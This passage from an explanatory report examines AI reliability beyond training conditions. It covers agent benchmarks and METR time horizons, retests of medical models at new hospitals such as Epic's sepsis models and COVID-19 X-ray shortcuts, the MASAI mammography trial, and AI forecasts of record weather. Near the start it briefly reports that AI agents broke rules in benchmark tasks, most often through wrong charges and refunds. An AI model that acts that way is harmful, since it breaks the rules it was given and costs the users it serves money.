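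| Predictability | Calibration improved noticeably; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Surprisingly, models handled real technical faults better than a casual rewording of the request, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Models that reason at length before acting were generally more reliable than those that don't, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy did.

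The overall score summarizes these trends imperfectly. Two of the three robustness measures, which make up two-ninths of the score, were already near their maximum for most models and had little room to rise. The predictability measure, by contrast, can rise simply because accuracy does. An agent that succeeds half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that succeeds 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.91. Both agents are perfectly calibrated, but each states the same confidence whether it succeeds or fails. Some of the small gain in reliability may therefore reflect only the gain in accuracy.

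The settings may also have put newer models at a disadvantage. Users cannot turn off randomness in reasoning models, so these ran with their default settings, while the older models mostly ran with randomness off. This could explain part of the lag in consistency, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the reasoning models were generally more reliable.

The number of tasks limits precision more than the number of runs does, since five runs of one task are a cluster of related cases. If each task's average is treated as one observation, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±11 percentage points for accuracy on GAIA and ±27 points on the 26 airline tasks. Comparisons between models are more precise because all the models attempted the same tasks. But the margins depend on the assumption that the tasks are a random sample of what users will ask, which Mukundan and colleagues say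 needs justification.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also ran each benchmark with only one version of the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, and another version might have produced quite different results. Errors in a benchmark can also distort the measures. Agents looked more overconfident on the full set of airline tasks than on the corrected set, because some had done a task correctly and confidently but were marked as failing because the answer key was wrong.

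### Whether high accuracy would be enough

Rabanser and colleagues accept that these measures would become redundant at perfect accuracy, since a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. But they say current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and below that level it still matters whether a user can plan around the failures. They expect models to continue to fall short because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

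That last point is weak for a user whose work stays the same. As models improve, they may handle an airline's refund requests easily even if new benchmarks are hard. The objection also becomes stronger as accuracy rises. If accuracy is 99% and runs are independent, the share of tasks with five straight successes must be between 95% and 99%, so measuring it adds little.

Over longer use, the difference is large again. An agent with a 1% chance of failing on each run of every task would almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000 runs of any given task, while an agent whose failures were all on the same 1% of tasks would never fail on the other 99%.

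Rabanser and colleagues also point out that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who asks for ideas ten times wants ten different answers. For such uses, they suggest leaving out some of the measures.

### Success in unfamiliar environments

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can handle unfamiliar tasks. Its puzzle-like environments come without instructions, so the agent has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%.

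In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that ARC Prize verified the result. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up.

The rise from under 1% to 70.3% on the standard set-up is strong evidence against the claim that deep networks can only interpolate among their training examples, at least if that means they must fail when the rules are new. It also supports the developers who expect broad training to keep reducing the share of cases that models cannot handle. The test was public for eight months, so some of the improvement may come from preparation for this type of puzzle, but the change is still very large.

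The gap of almost 30 points between the two set-ups shows that the surrounding software can determine whether a model solves an unfamiliar task, so a score applies to a model together with its set-up. A company that builds its own agent around the same model cannot assume it will get either result. Mistakes in a puzzle are also harmless, so an agent can learn the rules by making them, but it can't safely learn the rules of a hospital's prescription system that way.

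### How task length falls with the required success rate

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. With t for the human time and h for the 50% horizon, the curve has this form:

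P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon measures difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

In February 2026, METR initially estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed 50% of the time on tasks 14.5 hours long and 80% of the time on tasks 1 hour 3 minutes long. The higher success rate therefore required tasks about a fourteenth as long.

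If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be about nine seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could greatly change the result. So this extrapolation could be far off, but it shows how little a long 50% horizon establishes about 99% reliability. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%, since the trends at those two levels are very similar.

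The 50% horizons are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March, after METR had corrected a mistake in its method, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and for many of the longest, the time a human would need was only a guess. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the suite can no longer rank the strongest models well.

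The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

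*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### From test tasks to delegated work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can check their results. Much real work depends on earlier conversations or knowledge of a company's systems, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Agents' performance also dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole rather than using automatic checks. In a note on the updated suite, METR (2026) stresses the importance of defining the distribution of tasks that a horizon is meant to describe.

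The November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes one task in which models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

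Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a similar shortfall when it gave six models tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The most direct evidence on delegated work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how coding agents speed up the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. A researcher who mostly delegates that kind of coding would find the agents far less reliable than the average suggests.

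*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that popular forecasts greatly overestimate what agents can do. Naam extends METR's results with a general capability index and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and nine minutes. The ratios are 33 and 41 when he compares estimates for the same models.

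Those ratios exaggerate the gap if the extrapolated horizon is too long, and METR had stopped trusting its measurements at much shorter horizons. Impossible requests can also greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible for anyone, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if 20% are impossible, it has to succeed on all the others.

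## Retests of medical models at new hospitals

A hospital that buys a medical model often knows only how the model did somewhere else, whereas OpenAI and Google can measure how their agents do on real work because much of that work happens inside their own companies. To find out more, researchers test the finished model on data from a different site, period or population, which is called external validation. Most models rank patients somewhat less accurately at a new hospital, but the change varies so much that the average is a poor predictor for any one hospital. A randomised trial can establish whether using a model helps, but only for one version in one setting.

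### Real changes with unknown causes

In a laboratory experiment, researchers choose how to change the data. When the company tests its scan-reading model at a second hospital, the patients, scanners, doctors and record-keeping all change at once. A lower score is direct evidence that the model performs worse there, but it doesn't show which change caused the drop.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the model ranks patients well but flags too many healthy ones, a new threshold may be enough. If it relies on a shortcut, the company needs different training data. If patients at the new hospital are harder to diagnose, perhaps no model would do much better. To check this last possibility, the company would need the same control as in WILDS, a model trained on labelled scans from the new hospital.

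### Average drops and their spread

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deaths, sepsis and other emergencies in intensive care. Only 84 tested their model at a hospital that had not supplied training data, although the share rose from 7% in 2018 to 24% in 2022. On average, AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital. A model that fell from 0.80 to 0.763 would lose about an eighth of its advantage over random guessing, which scores 0.5.

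Individual changes in AUROC ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, far more variation than chance would produce. AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies and rose by more than 0.05 in about one in 18. Results can differ in direction even for a single model. The transformer in the kidney-injury comparison lost 0.012 at one outside hospital and gained 0.038 at another. The estimate of the average loss is fairly precise, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.052, but a hospital choosing a model has to consider how widely individual results vary.

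Part of the average drop may have nothing to do with the new hospitals. When a study compared several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded the one that did best on the original data. The top score in such a comparison tends to be partly luck, so it would probably fall a little on any new data. Seventy of the 84 studies used one or both of two public American datasets, and 36 used nothing else, so the studies are better evidence about moving a model between American intensive-care units than about moving it to another country.

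The average drop in radiology looks similar, but there is less evidence for it. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found only six recent studies of CT and MRI models that met its criteria, with a median AUROC drop of about 0.03. It also cites an older review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10.

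A small drop in AUROC can accompany a large change in errors at a fixed threshold. When one of the six models, which detects neck fractures, was tested on older trauma patients, its sensitivity rose only from 85% to 86%, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. It would wrongly flag 30 of every 100 patients without a fracture, instead of six. The estimate is rough because the study had only 50 patients with fractures and 50 without. In two of the other studies, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, as would happen if a model gave lower scores to everyone at the new site.

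One network that looks for signs of multiple sclerosis in brain scans scored 0.836 on outside data. Its score rose to 0.933 when its developers added artificially generated lesions to the training scans.

### Missed melanomas in Barcelona

An overall score can also hide a much worse result for the most dangerous disease. Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroPlast*, trained a small research network to sort skin photographs from Vienna into seven diagnoses, then tested it unchanged on photographs from Barcelona. Its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and the share of melanomas it detected, the most urgent diagnosis, fell from 45.2% to 18.6%.

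The network had already missed more than half of these cases in Vienna. Its overall accuracy there was still high because ordinary moles made up 67% of the photographs and it recognised 95.6% of them. Leakage also inflated that accuracy slightly, because photographs of the same mole appeared in both the training and the test data. When the researchers prevented this, accuracy fell to 79.5%.

Vaussenat and colleagues state that the network is not fit for clinical use. Under the same stricter test in Vienna, a standard network pretrained on everyday photographs reached 85.0%. The result therefore does not show how well commercial products find melanomas, but it is a good reason to retest a model separately on each dangerous condition.

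The same researchers also retested a pneumonia model, whose problem looks easier to fix. They trained it on chest X-rays of children in Guangzhou and tested it on X-rays from Qatar and Bangladesh, where accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%. The model still caught 99.4% of pneumonia cases but wrongly flagged about 41% of healthy patients. Its AUROC was 0.949, so it ranked patients well and mainly needed a higher threshold. A hospital could set that threshold using a modest number of local X-rays with known diagnoses.

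### The Epic sepsis models

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on data from three sites.

Outside researchers got much lower figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering 11 sites and more than 900,000 patients, and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). It also reported pooled AUROCs for four of Epic's other models.

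| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled outside AUROC | Range across outside sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

On average, the deterioration model performed almost exactly as Epic had reported, so models don't always do much worse outside the developer's own sites. But every model's performance varied between sites. In the same study, the sepsis model scored 0.54 at one hospital and 0.72 at another, so a researcher who retested it at only one of them could have called it useless or moderately good, depending on the hospital.

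Version 1 was a logistic regression trained with a penalty on large weights, so models other than deep networks can also fail at new hospitals. Following Lukas's advice to prefer simple models where conditions change would not have prevented this failure.

In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the model on 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston in 2023. The model raised an alert in the six hours before onset for only 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis at some point in their stay, the median warning time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

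Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, which ran silently on the same patients. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

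| Health system | AUROC | Threshold needed (0–100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Flagged scores per sepsis case within four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 69 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 60 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 24 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 43 |

Version 2 is clearly better, but most of its alarms are false. It wrongly flagged about seven patients for every correct one at Michigan, and about three at Oregon. The thresholds also differ so much that a hospital could not safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, it would have had fewer false alarms but caught less than 60% of its cases.

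The 60% figure excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis in the first hour before a blood count is available. The study left them out on Epic's recommendation because scores are unstable during that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

All four health systems had tuned version 2 on their own past patients. The study therefore tests how well a locally tuned model works on later patients, and provides less evidence about using an unchanged model at a new hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. The untuned model's AUROC by the usual method was 0.86, well within the range of the tuned versions.

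The usual method gives each patient one score, which Tuttle and colleagues argue overstates the model's accuracy. For a patient who develops sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. For other patients, it takes the highest score of their whole stay, but half of them stayed less than five hours, which left little time for false alarms. The researchers therefore also checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. By this method, AUROC was 0.62 and the model raised about 24 false alarms for every correct one, compared with six by the usual method. Doctors receive alerts one at a time, so the hourly figures are closer to what they would experience.

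### Why scores change between hospitals

The mix of patients can change an AUROC even if the model scores each kind of patient as before. Suppose a model ranks a sepsis patient above someone with a minor injury 95% of the time, but above a seriously ill patient without sepsis only 70% of the time. If 80% of the patients without sepsis have minor injuries and the rest are seriously ill, the AUROC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. At a specialist hospital where only 20% have minor injuries, it is 0.75.

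In Tuttle's results, the sepsis model scored 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69 at the same hospitals over the same weeks. The model should therefore score lower at a hospital with mostly elderly patients, whatever else differs. Patient mix may also explain why version 2 did best at MetroHealth, where half of all visits lasted about five hours or less and few patients had sepsis.

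Imaging equipment affects images in ways that doctors learn to ignore. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) found in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that the contrast and sharpness of a chest X-ray, which depend on the machine and its settings, can serve as misleading clues to the diagnosis. A model that relies on these clues may fail when a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, even if its patients stay the same.

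Hospitals also record diseases differently. Most outside researchers tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model against a clinical definition of sepsis that Epic had not trained it on, so some of its apparent errors were disagreements about what counts as sepsis. A hospital that uses yet another definition would get a different score from the same predictions. Unlabelled data cannot reveal these differences in definition.

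One way treatment can distort a retest is by affecting the model's score. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Such a model can look accurate in the records without giving the doctor any new information. To check for this, researchers discard all scores recorded after the first sign that the doctor suspected an infection. When Wong and colleagues did so for version 2, its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* shows that the result depends on which sign the researchers choose. Under one common definition of sepsis, removing scores recorded after the first orders for cultures and antibiotics did not lower the model's AUROC, but removing those recorded after the first lactate test lowered it to 0.75.

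Once doctors act on a model's alerts, they change the outcomes that researchers use to judge it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If prompt antibiotics prevent 20 of those cases, the records will show only 20 correct alarms, and the model will look half as precise as it was. Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is, because common definitions count a patient as septic only if a doctor has ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert encourages doctors to order both. Ostermayer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected their results. Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem because the model at their hospitals was not yet showing alerts to doctors.

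### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported very high accuracy. Most lacked access to hospital data, so they combined X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one public collection with X-rays of other people from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind, with 408 COVID-19 images, mostly taken from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 images without the disease from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, much like age in the blood-test project.

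Networks trained on this dataset did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues looked for the clues the networks had used. Maps of the most influential parts of each image often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, which had a different style in each source. When the researchers swapped these markers between images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 changed significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 collection, raised the predicted odds.

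The researchers tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a pretrained network, lost as much performance as the deep ones. Label differences were also an unlikely cause, because the drop remained when the researchers counted only Spanish patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of the disease. Taking all the training images from one region did not help either. Networks trained on the Spanish data, in which both groups came from the Valencia area, did well on held-out images but badly on the American dataset.

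Other teams found similar drops. In *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), a model scored 0.96 on held-out data from the source it was trained on and 0.63 on data from a new source. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) retested influential models on hospital images and concluded that scores on a popular public dataset were inflated.

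External validation revealed the flaws in these models, but it can miss a shortcut that works at both sites. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If COVID-19 patients at two hospitals are more likely than other patients to be men, or to be too ill to stand for the usual view, a model can pass a test at the second hospital without detecting the disease. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance, even though the networks kept half of that performance on the data from Spain.

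### What the MASAI trial adds

A retest measures a model's predictions, whereas a randomised trial measures what happens when people use them. One such trial, MASAI, tested AI in breast-cancer screening in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas for them.

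Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, a rise of 29%, and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to a summary in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Detecting more cancers does not by itself establish a benefit, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

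Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and with an upper limit of 1.18 they narrowly could. The interval also includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

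Sensitivity, the share of all recorded cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In the AI group, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and another 1.55 were diagnosed between rounds (interval cancers), which gives a sensitivity of about 80%. Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening, since AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Many of the remaining 1.2 may be tumours that the next round of screening would have caught, and some may be harmless. The European panel considers a real benefit likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Nobody yet knows whether the system prevents deaths.

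Researchers could not have got these results by running the AI on stored mammograms. If the AI flags a spot that both radiologists dismissed years ago, there is usually no biopsy to settle who was right. In the trial, radiologists could act on the flag and call the woman back. The results also reflect how radiologists respond to the AI, which they may trust too much or ignore. Because the trial assigned women to the two groups at random, the groups should differ in little except how radiologists read their mammograms, so the comparison is fair even if nobody knows which features the AI uses.

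Even a randomised trial cannot show that a system will work in a new setting. If the AI relied on a shortcut that worked in Sweden, it would have helped Swedish women but could still fail elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, reports a pooled AUROC of about 0.89 for AI systems working alone, but the expected range for a new programme is 0.73 to 0.96. The review also reports that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one system, has shown an increase in cancer detection.

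England is now running a larger trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). Recruitment had begun by early December (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

### How long a trial result stays valid

A trial result applies for as long as the software, the way radiologists use it, the equipment and the women screened stay close to those in the trial. Software tends to change first. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, a commercial system, but version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the final results came out. The wait for final results is hard to avoid because interval cancers must be counted for two years after the last woman is screened.

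Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, tested an old and a new version of a model on 117,709 old mammography examinations from Norway. The new version was better on average, with an AUROC of 0.928 instead of 0.908. It gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, giving the highest score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the old version.

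Individual scores changed in both directions, which the averages do not show. Under the new version, 23 of the 200 interval cancers rose to the highest score and 24 fell below it. In a programme that uses the score to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram, some women with cancer would now have their mammograms read by one radiologist instead of two. The new version also gave the highest score to 10.7% of all examinations, up from 10.1%, which would slightly increase the workload.

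These results make it unlikely that the update did serious harm, but they come from only two Norwegian centres, which used a single type of machine. The retest used stored images, so it can't show how radiologists respond to the new scores. Regulators in the United States and Europe have cleared version 2.1 for use, but it has not been tested in MASAI. England's trial faces the same difficulty, because if a supplier updates its software during the three years, the organisers will have to keep testing an outdated version or combine results from different versions.

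## Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, so weather is an unusually good test of how deep networks handle events beyond their training data. On records set in 2018 and 2020, a physics-based model beat the leading AI models of the time, although most of the AI models were more accurate on average. Newer AI models that forecast a range of outcomes have since overtaken physics-based ones on local records. Experiments suggest that a network can forecast a local record if its training data include similar events of comparable strength elsewhere in the world, but there is little evidence that it can learn to do so from weaker events alone.

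### Why weather is a clean test

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for how air and heat move through it. An AI weather model learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. It takes in the current state x(t), outputs the state a few hours later, typically six, and then uses that output as its next input to reach the following days:

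x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t))

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They now forecast ordinary weather better than physics-based models. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat ECMWF's main physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 measures.

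Record-breaking temperatures are easy to identify as unfamiliar cases. A temperature higher than any in the training data for that place and month is outside the training range, so researchers don't have to choose a measure of novelty. Such cases keep occurring because the climate is warming, which makes the process that produces the weather non-stationary.

The physics-based model serves as a control because its equations hold in record heat as well as in mild weather. However, it approximates small-scale processes such as storm clouds with formulas that can work less well in extreme conditions. A heatwave that both kinds of model miss may have been hard to predict, but if only the AI model misses it, the cause is more likely to be something it failed to learn.

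### Records in 2018 and 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the years the AI models had trained on. They counted any value beyond those limits in 2018 or 2020 as a record. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

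The researchers compared ECMWF's physics-based model, HRES, with three AI models: GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and FuXi, from a team in Shanghai. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three AI models forecast wind better at nearly all lead times. But HRES forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than every AI model at almost every lead time. The gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead and narrowed beyond five days.

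The AI forecasts were generally too cool in record heat and too warm in record cold. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the old record, as if each forecast had a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data. A model that could never forecast above the old record would be at least 5°C too low when a heatwave broke that record by 5°C. HRES also tended to underestimate heat and wind records, but by much less, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

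The AI models also forecast too few records, and their forecasts of when and where records would occur were correlated. Zhang and colleagues infer from this that the models err on the same events, perhaps because they learned from the same data. Forecasts from accurate models would also be correlated, but these models all erred in the same direction. A weather service that ran all three would therefore have less protection against errors than if the models erred independently.

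These records are far from independent, because one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells for days. HRES still performed best when only the largest record per cell and month was counted, which removes some of this dependence. It also performed best in 2018, in different climate zones, and when it and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were compared against the same reference data. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for its lead, even though the effective sample size is much smaller than 162,751.

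### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing weather forecasts only on record-hot days makes good forecasts look too cool. The weather may turn out hotter or cooler than a good forecast, and selecting record-hot days mostly selects days when it turned out hotter. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains the same bias with a shop that reviews its sales forecasts only on days when the strawberries sell out by midday. The shop will find those forecasts too low, even if they are right on average over the year. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes the bad incentive that results. If people check forecasts only after catastrophes, a forecaster's best strategy is to always predict one.

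The same bias can look like an inability to extrapolate. Suppose a model forecasts the average outcome perfectly, its forecasts explain a share R of the variation in temperature, and forecasts and temperatures are jointly normally distributed. On days that turn out d degrees above normal, its forecasts are too low by (1 − R)d on average. If R is 90%, they average 1°C too low on days 10°C above normal and 1.5°C too low on days 15°C above. An error that grows linearly with the size of the event therefore doesn't prove that a model can't extrapolate beyond its training range.

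Zhang and colleagues guarded against the dilemma in three ways. First, they also reported errors over all weather, where a model that habitually exaggerated would score badly. Second, they counted false alarms as well as missed records, and HRES still did better. Third, they selected cases by forecast instead of by outcome, using only those in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate, though on far fewer cases.

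These checks make it unlikely that HRES did better by exaggerating. They do less to rule out smoothing as a cause. The AI models were trained to minimise their average error, which favours a blurred average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one sharp outcome. But the AI models were furthest behind a day or two ahead, when the weather is most predictable and smoothing should matter least. The AI models probably did have trouble with record-breaking weather, but the test may overstate how much.

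### Forecasts with a range of outcomes

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each produce a single forecast. A researcher quoted in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) calls them an "older generation". Newer probabilistic models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts from the same starting point. If five of 50 forecasts exceed the old record, the model gives a 10% chance of a new record.

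Researchers can score such probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, which Rabanser and colleagues also used for AI agents' stated confidence. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of a record is 10%, a forecaster who always states 10% scores 0.09 on average, one who always states 0% scores 0.10, and one who always states 100% scores 0.90. When the score is averaged over all days, forecasters do best by stating their honest probabilities, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

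Two papers from October 2026 tested probabilistic models on records and reached the opposite conclusion from Zhang and colleagues. *Beyond the record* (2026) examined heat, cold and wind records set in 2022 and found that probabilistic AI models beat leading physics-based systems for most variables and lead times. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that probabilistic AI models, including Google's GenCast, scored better and missed fewer records than physics-based models. Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same data, but these results contradict that expectation for local records.

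Messori and colleagues concluded in November that physics-based models were still better at forecasting record-breaking weather. But their review of 73 studies left out preprints, and almost all the record tests it covered used models that give a single forecast, so the October papers are better evidence about current systems.

A local record may still be ordinary by global standards. Zhang and colleagues also defined records by month, so a record January temperature may be normal for the same place in April. To test whether a network can forecast events stronger than any in its training data, researchers have to control what that data includes.

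### Training without the strongest cyclones

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that needs little compute to train. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. The researchers created artificial gray swans by deleting from the training data every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made other training sets without a random quarter of the data, or without the strong cyclones of one ocean. They trained five copies of the model on each of five datasets and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, in which pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

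| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
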